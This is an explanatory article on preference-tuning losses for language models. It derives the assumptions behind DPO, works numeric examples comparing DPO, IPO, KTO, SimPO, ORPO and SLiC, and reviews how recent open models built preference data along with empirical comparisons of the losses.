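# Making the hidden assumptions of preference-tuning objectives explicit and auditable

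## What is a preference-tuning objective made of?

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer a judge prefers, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. It usually comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Some qualities, such as politeness or tone, have no single correct example to imitate. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

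A preference-tuning objective, or loss, is the formula that training minimises. It takes the recorded judgements and the model's current probabilities and returns a single number, which falls as the model fits the judgements better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, DPO. DPO is an offline loss, meaning that training uses a fixed set of recorded judgements and samples no new answers. IPO, KTO and SimPO are later offline losses.

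An offline loss leads to a sensible goal only if certain conditions hold for the judges, the answers they saw and the model at the start of training. Developers could write these conditions down, test some of them against data and argue for the rest. Statisticians have methods for doing this with their own models' assumptions, but there is no established practice for preference losses. The derivation of DPO is a good place to find the conditions because its algebra requires them.

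### From a comparison to a recorded vote

Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

A training set stores this event as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. The triple leaves out why the second answer won (the name, the caveat and the greater length are all possible reasons), how strongly the person preferred it, and who the person was. "Annotator" means whoever or whatever chose the winner, whether a person, another language model or a fixed rule.

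To train on the triple, we need the model to assign a number to each answer. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for each. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) writes the probability of a whole answer as the product of these token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model gives the answer a probability of 0.18. A model treated as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ is called a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

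The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a second, frozen model, usually a copy of the SFT model. Training discourages the first model from moving away from it. Suppose only three answers to the South African question exist, and the reference policy gives "Zuma" a probability of 0.5, "Ramaphosa" 0.3 and "I am not sure" 0.2.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference:

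$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. A policy that assigns 0.2 to "Zuma", 0.6 to "Ramaphosa", and leaves "I am not sure" at 0.2 has a divergence of $0.2\log 0.4 + 0.6\log 2 + 0$, or about 0.23. A policy that always answers "Ramaphosa" has a divergence of $\log(1/0.3)$, or about 1.20. If a policy assigns any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference, the divergence is infinite.

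### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts with a model of the vote. The first premise, a shared score, is that every answer has a score $r^*(x,y)$, often called its reward, which nobody observes directly and which is the same whoever is judging. Liu, Shi and Sun call the corresponding assumption about annotators homogeneous feedback.

The second premise, logistic choice, turns scores into votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

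$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose "Ramaphosa" has a score of 2, "I am not sure" a score of 1 and "Zuma" a score of 0. Annotators then choose "Ramaphosa" over "Zuma" with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, and "I am not sure" over "Zuma" with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Adding ten to all three scores would not change these probabilities, so we can infer the differences between scores from votes, but not their absolute level.

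Next comes a statement of what the developer wants. The goal is a policy whose answers score highly on average but which stays near the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference. DPO inherits this goal from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure in which developers train a separate reward model on the votes and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores under it. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The third premise, a fixed reference, is that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$ stay constant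 during training and that distance from that particular model is the right thing to penalise.

In the example, with $\beta = 1$, keeping the reference policy earns an average score of 0.8 and pays no penalty, for a total of 0.80. Always answering "Ramaphosa" earns 2 and pays 1.20, which comes to 0.80 again. The best policy lies somewhere between, and a short calculation finds it. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

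$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper distribution. The quantity to minimise is then a genuine KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. Since a KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical, the best policy is

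$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescales the results. Its derivation allows any distribution over answers, as Rafailov and colleagues state in their appendix, where they assume "a general non-parametric policy class". The fourth premise is this flexible policy, meaning that the trained model must be able to represent whatever distribution the formula produces.

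With $\beta = 1$ the example works out as follows.

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Reweighted | Best policy | $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ramaphosa" | 0.30 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.680 | 0.82 |
| "I am not sure" | 0.20 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.167 | −0.18 |
| "Zuma" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.153 | −1.18 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 3.260 | 1.000 | |

This policy reaches 1.18 on the objective. Raising $\beta$ to 2 reduces the probability of "Ramaphosa" to 0.50, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 increases it to 0.89.

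The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use for a real model. Nobody knows the scores, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round both problems by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward $\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y)$, the score that a policy (here $\pi^*$) assigns to an answer through its probability relative to the reference. The last column of the table lists these values. Each equals the original score minus $\log Z$, which is 1.18, so the differences between answers are unchanged. "Ramaphosa" still scores 2 more than "Zuma", and "I am not sure" still scores 1 more than "Zuma".

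Only differences matter to a Bradley–Terry vote. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out when the expression for the reward goes into the vote model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big)$$

The method relies on this cancellation, which depends on the first two premises together. If votes depended on anything other than score differences, $Z(x)$ would not in general cancel. The reference must also give every answer a nonzero probability, since otherwise the ratios are undefined. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same votes and the same best policy, and each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form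 $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

The last step is ordinary statistics. The formula above gives the probability of each recorded vote if $\pi^*$ is the true best policy. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and choose $\theta$ to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

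Here $\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the trainable policy's probability for the answer to the reference policy's. The loss uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and it takes about four lines of code.

### What one vote does, and what many votes add up to

Return to the vote for "Ramaphosa" over "Zuma". At the start of training the policy is normally a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance of the observed vote is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The gradient, which determines how the parameters change, is

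$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is short for $\hat r_{\pi_\theta}$, the implicit reward under the current policy. A training step goes against the gradient, so it pushes towards the winner and away from the loser, with a weight that depends on how badly the current policy predicts the vote. The weight (leaving $\beta$ aside) begins at 0.5. It falls to 0.12 once the implicit reward of "Ramaphosa" exceeds that of "Zuma" by 2, and it would be 0.88 if the gap were 2 in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model's text degenerate.

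Real votes conflict, and the conflict is what stops the push. Let a fraction $p$ of a very large number of annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $u$ be the current gap in implicit reward. Each vote for $y_1$ raises the gap with weight $1-\sigma(u)$, and each vote for $y_2$ lowers it with weight $\sigma(u)$. The average push is

$$p\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) - (1-p)\,\sigma(u) = p - \sigma(u)$$

which vanishes exactly when $\sigma(u) = p$. If 88% of votes favour "Ramaphosa" over "Zuma", the gap settles at 2, the true difference in scores.

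Those votes do not determine the score of "I am not sure". The fifth premise, coverage, therefore requires the comparisons to link all the answers the policy could give, though they need not include every pair. Votes between "Ramaphosa" and "Zuma" and between "I am not sure" and "Zuma" are enough, because each answer has the same score in every comparison and the remaining gap follows by subtraction. The gaps determine the policy, since its probabilities must add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues mention this premise only briefly, as a "suitable assumption of the preference data distribution" under which the estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer as data accumulate.

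The population target of a loss is the policy that minimising it would produce with unlimited votes and a fully flexible model. For DPO, this target is $\pi^*$, the solution of the KL-regularised goal under the true scores, provided that all five premises hold.

| Premise | Formal statement | Where the derivation uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared score | One function $r^*(x,y)$ describes every annotator | Model of the vote |
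| Logistic choice | The chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores | Model of the vote; cancellation of $Z(x)$ |
| Fixed reference | The goal is expected $r^*$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a frozen $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\beta > 0$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) > 0$ for every answer | Statement of the goal; inversion |
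| Flexible policy | Some setting of $\theta$ reproduces $\pi^*$ for every prompt | Closed-form optimum; replacement of $\pi^*$ by $\pi_\theta$ |
| Coverage | Compared pairs connect all possible answers to each prompt, with unlimited votes on each pair | Minimum of the loss |

The shared-score and logistic-choice premises describe annotators, the coverage premise describes the dataset, and the flexible-policy premise describes the model and its training. The fixed reference is mostly a decision about what to aim for, so no number of annotators' votes could confirm or refute it.

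### Who casts the votes now

In the original experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, people supplied the preferences for two of the three tasks. For summarization, they chose between summaries of Reddit posts. For dialogue, they marked the better of two replies in a set of 170,000 dialogues released by Anthropic. For the third task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, a sentiment classifier labelled the pairs.

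In most of the popular datasets, a strong language model now rates the outputs of other models, according to Lambert's chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* in an online textbook on RLHF. Recent technical reports on open models fit that description, though in some of them nothing compares the two answers.

The clearest case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Lambert is on the team). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training the models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the team took 200,000 prompts and had two models answer each one. The answer from Qwen 3 32B was always labeled "preferred", and the answer from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, was always labeled "dispreferred". The aim was to improve reasoning more than to capture taste. Training Olmo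 3 further to imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse, but training on the contrast between strong and weak answers still helped on many tests. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the DPO stage raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7, though it lowered the score on another mathematics test, MATH, from 94.4 to 92.4.

The version of Olmo 3 that answers directly was trained on a mixture of preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a rule labelled 125,000 of them. For another part of the mixture, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 open models.

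LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese and English models, ends its training with DPO and uses no reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the developers sampled four answers from the SFT model, which also served as the reference policy. The model gpt-oss-120b then rated each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10, or for safety from 1 to 5 on safety prompts. The highest-rated answer became the winner and the lowest-rated the loser. For helpfulness, the developers kept a pair only if the winner scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points, and they dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports 154,561 final pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger, with $\beta = 0.5$.

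Jais 2, a family of Arabic-centred models, also relied on a language model as judge. *Jais 2* (2026) reports more than 200,000 pairs, built from public preference collections with rewritten prompts. A "frontier LLM" criticised answers and supplied a preferred one. The developers of Index SLM used their own reward model to score sampled answers to writing prompts. For safety, they used a rule that ranked a refusal, written by the SFT model under a special instruction, above the same model's ordinary answer. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100,000 pairs in total and sets $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used.

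Offline losses are far from universal. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course based on the same textbook, judges that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. Where a program can check the answer, developers often don't need preference votes. Mellum 2's training ends with reinforcement learning on such checks because, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every training prompt allows an unambiguous test of correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, notes that work on checkable reasoning and on agents often skips preference tuning. Index SLM's developers saw the largest benefit from preference learning in tasks where one can tell a better answer from a worse one but cannot list the right answers in advance. They used DPO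 to target writing, instruction following and safety.

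## How do different losses turn the same votes into different models?

IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and SLiC can all train on the same records as DPO, but each applies a different loss to them. Their population targets therefore differ, and a small example shows how far apart they can be.

### The formulas

Several of the losses use the log-ratio from DPO's implicit reward, without the factor $\beta$:

$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

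In this notation the DPO loss for one vote is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)$.

IPO, or Identity Preference Optimization, comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It replaces DPO's logistic curve with a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

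In IPO, $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO, and a single vote pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards $1/(2\tau)$. An IPO vote therefore narrows the gap once it has passed $1/(2\tau)$, whereas a DPO vote always pushes it wider, with less force as the gap grows.

KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs no pairs. It learns from single answers that carry the label "desirable" or "undesirable", and its shape borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define the loss for one answer as

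$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho_\theta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of label counts, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference, so an answer counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds the policy's own average. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling new answers, so the implementation estimates it by pairing prompts with other prompts' answers. The gradient calculation treats $z_0$ as a constant. To train on preference pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues label every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, which they call a naive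 assumption.

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) and ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimization) drop the reference policy. Both use a length-adjusted probability, $\bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer doesn't score lower merely for being long. The SimPO loss is

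$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\beta\log\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)-\gamma\big)$$

where $\beta$ scales the difference between the two answers and the margin $\gamma$ is an amount by which the winner should lead. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary imitation of the winner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}-\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

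The fractions are the odds of producing each answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term against the imitation term.

SLiC, or Sequence Likelihood Calibration, is older than DPO and uses a hinge, a penalty that falls in a straight line and then stops at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\left(0,\ \delta-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)+\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

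Here $\delta$ is the lead in log-probability at which a vote stops changing the model. The second term, a regulariser with weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}$, rewards the model for keeping high probability on answers that the reference policy would produce.

### Two answers and an 80% majority

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, each one token long. Annotators prefer A 80% of the time. The reference policy gives A a probability of 10%, so its odds on A are 1 to 9. Let $\beta$ and $\tau$ both equal 1.

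Under DPO the gap in implicit reward settles at $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, so training multiplies the reference odds by 4:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = 4\times\frac{1}{9} = 0.444, \qquad \pi(A) = \frac{0.444}{1.444} \approx 31\%$$

The IPO loss depends on the difference $h = \rho_\theta(A)-\rho_\theta(B)$. A vote for A pulls $h$ towards $+0.5$ and a vote for B pulls it towards $-0.5$, so the average loss is $0.8(h-0.5)^2+0.2(h+0.5)^2$. This is smallest at the weighted average of the two targets, $h = 0.8\times 0.5-0.2\times 0.5 = 0.3$. The odds on A become $e^{0.3}/9 = 0.150$, and $\pi(A)$ is about 13%.

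SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ has the same logistic form as DPO but no reference odds to multiply. The odds on A are therefore 4, so $\pi(A)$ is 80%, which equals A's share of the vote. A margin of $\gamma = 0.5$ would raise $\pi(A)$ to 85%.

KTO turns each vote into two labelled answers. With $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$, and using $1-\sigma(-u)=\sigma(u)$, the average loss over both answers comes to

$$1-0.6\,\sigma\big(\rho_\theta(A)-z_0\big)+0.6\,\sigma\big(\rho_\theta(B)-z_0\big)$$

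With $z_0$ constant, as in the actual update, any rise in A's probability lowers this number, so training keeps raising $\pi(A)$ towards almost 100%. The factor 0.6 is the majority's lead, 80% minus 20%. A smaller lead would weaken the gradient, but $\pi(A)$ would still approach the same value. If the gradient also passed through $z_0$, $\pi(A)$ would instead approach about 78%, again for any majority above one half. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related criticism that KTO's training does not explicitly optimise the loss as stated.

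The SLiC hinge without its regulariser also moves the log-odds to a fixed value. Between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, votes for A push the log-odds up with total force 0.8 and votes for B push them down with force 0.2. Above $\delta$, only the votes for B still push, so the log-odds settle at $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the model gives A a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. ORPO's imitation term alone would give 80% and its preference term alone 67%. With $\lambda = 1$, the two together give 70%.

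Repeating the arithmetic for other majorities separates the losses more clearly.

| Loss | 51% prefer A | 80% prefer A | 99% prefer A | All prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.4% | 31% | 92% | 100% |
| IPO | 10.1% | 13% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| SimPO, zero margin | 51% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| ORPO, $\lambda=1$ | 51% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| SLiC hinge, $\delta=1$ | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% or more |
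| KTO, equal weights | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

DPO and IPO both use the size of the majority. Under DPO, the adjustment to the reference grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity, whereas under IPO it grows in proportion to the majority's lead, up to $1/(2\tau)$. KTO and the SLiC hinge without its regulariser use only the direction of the majority, so 51% and 99% majorities lead to the same policy. Adding SLiC's regulariser makes the policy depend on the majority's size again. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}=1$, a 60% majority for A gives A a probability of 30%, and an 80% majority gives it 70%.

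### Beta has no common unit

Setting $\beta$ and $\tau$ to 1 simplified the example but did not make the losses comparable, because the same symbol has a different effect in each formula. Changing its value in the 80% vote example shows this.

| $\beta$ (or $\tau$) | DPO | IPO | SimPO, zero margin | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 69% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 17% | 94% | almost 100% |
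| 1 | 31% | 13% | 80% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% | 53% | almost 100% |

A large $\beta$ brings DPO and IPO back to the reference policy's 10%, but moves SimPO towards an even split because SimPO has no reference policy. In KTO, $\beta$ changes how fast the model moves but not where it ends up.

No fixed conversion between DPO's $\beta$ and IPO's $\tau$ would make the two losses agree on every vote. To match DPO's 31% on the 80% vote, IPO would need a $\tau$ of 0.22. It would need 0.11 to match DPO on a 99% vote, and no positive $\tau$ would match it on a unanimous vote. SimPO's $\beta$ also differs from DPO's because it multiplies an average over tokens rather than a sum. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a SimPO $\beta$ of 1 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by only 0.005.

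Experiments with real models support this. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) searched for the best $\beta$ for each of eight losses. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on general instructions, the best values were 0.003 for DPO, 0.001 for IPO, 0.5 for ORPO and 1.0 for SimPO. For Qwen2.5 7B trained on mathematics, they were 0.1 for DPO, 0.05 for IPO, 0.001 for ORPO and 20 for SimPO. Giving every loss the same $\beta$ therefore doesn't compare them on equal terms, because a value that suits one loss can be far from the best value for another.

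### Unanimous and contradictory votes

The last column of the first table shows the problem that led to IPO. If everyone prefers A, the Bradley–Terry model can match the votes only with an infinite difference in score. An infinite difference outweighs any finite penalty, so DPO's target gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar and colleagues conclude that the regularisation grows weaker as the votes become more one-sided. IPO's gap cannot exceed $1/(2\tau)$, so the developer can still control the distance from the reference by setting $\tau$.

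Recorded votes are often unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. If 80% of people would prefer A and three of them vote, all three choose A about half the time. A single vote is always unanimous, and much of the data that developers now use has only one vote per pair, from one judge or one rule. The rule for Olmo 3's reasoning model always picks the larger model's answer, so a second vote would be the same as the first.

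Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a toy problem with three answers and one vote per pair, in which the first answer beat both others and the second beat the third. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always giving the first answer at every strength of regularisation they tried, while strong regularisation kept IPO close to the uniform reference. The experiment confirms the algebra, but its policy had only three parameters. A language model uses the same parameters for millions of prompts, so votes on similar prompts partly offset one another. Developers also stop training early, which Azar and colleagues acknowledge as a remedy. They suggest that RLHF may suffer less in practice because its separate reward model underfits the votes and so never reaches infinite scores. Early stopping is even more important for SimPO, which has no reference to limit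 how far the policy moves. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization*, training SimPO to convergence is never feasible.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attack DPO from the opposite side, where votes conflict. Their theorem concerns a prompt with two answers, of which a fraction $p$ of the votes, more than half, favours $y_a$. If

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_a \mid x) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)$$

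then the best policy under DPO still gives more probability to $y_b$, the minority's choice. The proof rearranges the odds formula used above. The running example meets the condition, since $0.8\times 0.1 = 0.08$ is less than $0.2\times 0.9 = 0.18$, and DPO duly leaves B at 69%. The KTO update, with equal weights and $z_0$ held constant, always raises the majority's answer relative to the other.

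Whether this counts against DPO depends on what the developer wanted. The policy with A at 31% exactly solves the objective DPO starts from, and its implicit reward still ranks A above B. A developer who trusts the reference policy would want a modest majority to move it modestly, but one who sees it as only a starting point would not, and could also lower $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the condition fails and A gets 64%. KTO's guarantee also has a drawback, because an answer preferred by just 51% of voters gets all the probability.

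KTO and DPO also treat a vote that the current policy predicts badly in different ways. DPO gives such a vote nearly its full weight, while KTO can give it much less. KTO's weighting factor is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is $\beta$ times the answer's distance from the reference point. This factor peaks at 0.25 and drops to 0.018 when $u$ is $-4$ for a desirable answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled data, but concede that it could also make KTO neglect answers that are hard to learn but necessary. They recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for data with more noise and more contradictions.

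### Do the differences survive real training?

Real runs have neither unlimited votes nor complete training, so the differences between population targets could shrink or vanish in practice.

In an early broad comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7 to 30 billion on three public feedback datasets. GPT-4 judged the models' outputs against the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. DPO did at least as well as SLiC at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. At 7 billion and below, no preference-tuning method added much to supervised fine-tuning. They also ran an offline version of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a dummy reward of +1 for every winner and −1 for every loser. It matched DPO on every model except Llama 30B. KTO matched or beat DPO on every model.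 In a later test on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 40.0 to 53.5.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and the main comparison used the same settings for every loss, apart from loss-specific ones. Sharing settings does not mean the losses were equally well tuned, since the same paper recommends a learning rate for KTO that is two to ten times DPO's.

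Gorbatovski and colleagues came much closer to tuning every loss equally. For each loss they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and, in most cases, three or four learning rates, and compared the best results. SimPO had only one learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter model. On summarization with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons against reference summaries. On mathematics with Qwen2.5 7B, the average score over six tests was 22.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 30.2% with DPO, 30.0% with IPO, 29.7% with ORPO and 28.9% with SimPO.

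One difference remained after tuning, between pairwise and pointwise losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, so their gradient depends on how the two answers compare. The other four losses are pointwise and push the winner up and the loser down separately. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, when trained with pairwise losses, and between 13.5% and 17.3% with pointwise ones. Mistral 7B showed the same split, as did Qwen2.5 14B on mathematics, but the smaller Llama and Qwen models did not show it clearly. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which does not affect their ranking. They did not test KTO, which also scores answers one at a time, so how it would compare under equal tuning is still unknown.

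Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested more losses with less tuning. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five runs each, and scored them on GSM8K. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the alternatives significantly beat DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO instead scored highest at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%, IPO at 81.4% and KTO at 80.2%.

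Both findings need cautious interpretation. A strict correction with five runs per loss can miss real effects, and ORPO's 4.1-point advantage over DPO fell short of the threshold. Li also used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 across the losses. With the margin Li chose for SimPO, this sets a target lead of 5 in average log-probability per token for the preferred response, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues tried target leads of at most 1. The setting may therefore explain SimPO's failure at the small scale, although SimPO ranked first at 7 billion parameters with the same setting. That ranking is uncertain because Li reran only the smaller models after discovering a bug that had made repeated runs identical, and because SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is no larger than the variation between DPO runs at 3 billion parameters.

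### The case that data and tuning matter more

There is a strong case that the choice of loss deserves little attention, partly because tuning a single loss can change the results so much. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the loss fixed at DPO and varied only the learning rate and $\beta$ across five sizes of Qwen3. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting beat the worst by about 295 Elo points (a rating scale borrowed from chess), equivalent to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's whole gain over the supervised model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO. The best settings did not carry over reliably to other model sizes or datasets. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a tunable $\beta$ to ASFT, a pointwise loss that had none, and its win rate on summarization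 rose by 43 points.

Mahadik and colleagues also found that the DPO loss on held-out votes predicted model quality poorly. The setting with the lowest held-out loss scored about halfway between the best and worst settings on their benchmarks. This weakens any argument based on population targets, because developers who select models by benchmark score are not selecting for closeness to the loss's minimum.

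The training data can affect results more than the choice of loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. With Reddit data alone, the model's summaries beat the human-written references 38% of the time under DPO, 51% under KTO and 35% under ORPO. When they switched to news data in which a larger model's summary was always the preferred one, the figures rose to 79%, 83% and 82%. Changing the data raised the win rate under each loss by at least 30 points and left the three within 5 points of one another. Training the model to imitate the larger model's summaries, without a preference loss, also reached 83%. However, the synthetic data made the model's output less varied. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's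 performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on the rejected ones.

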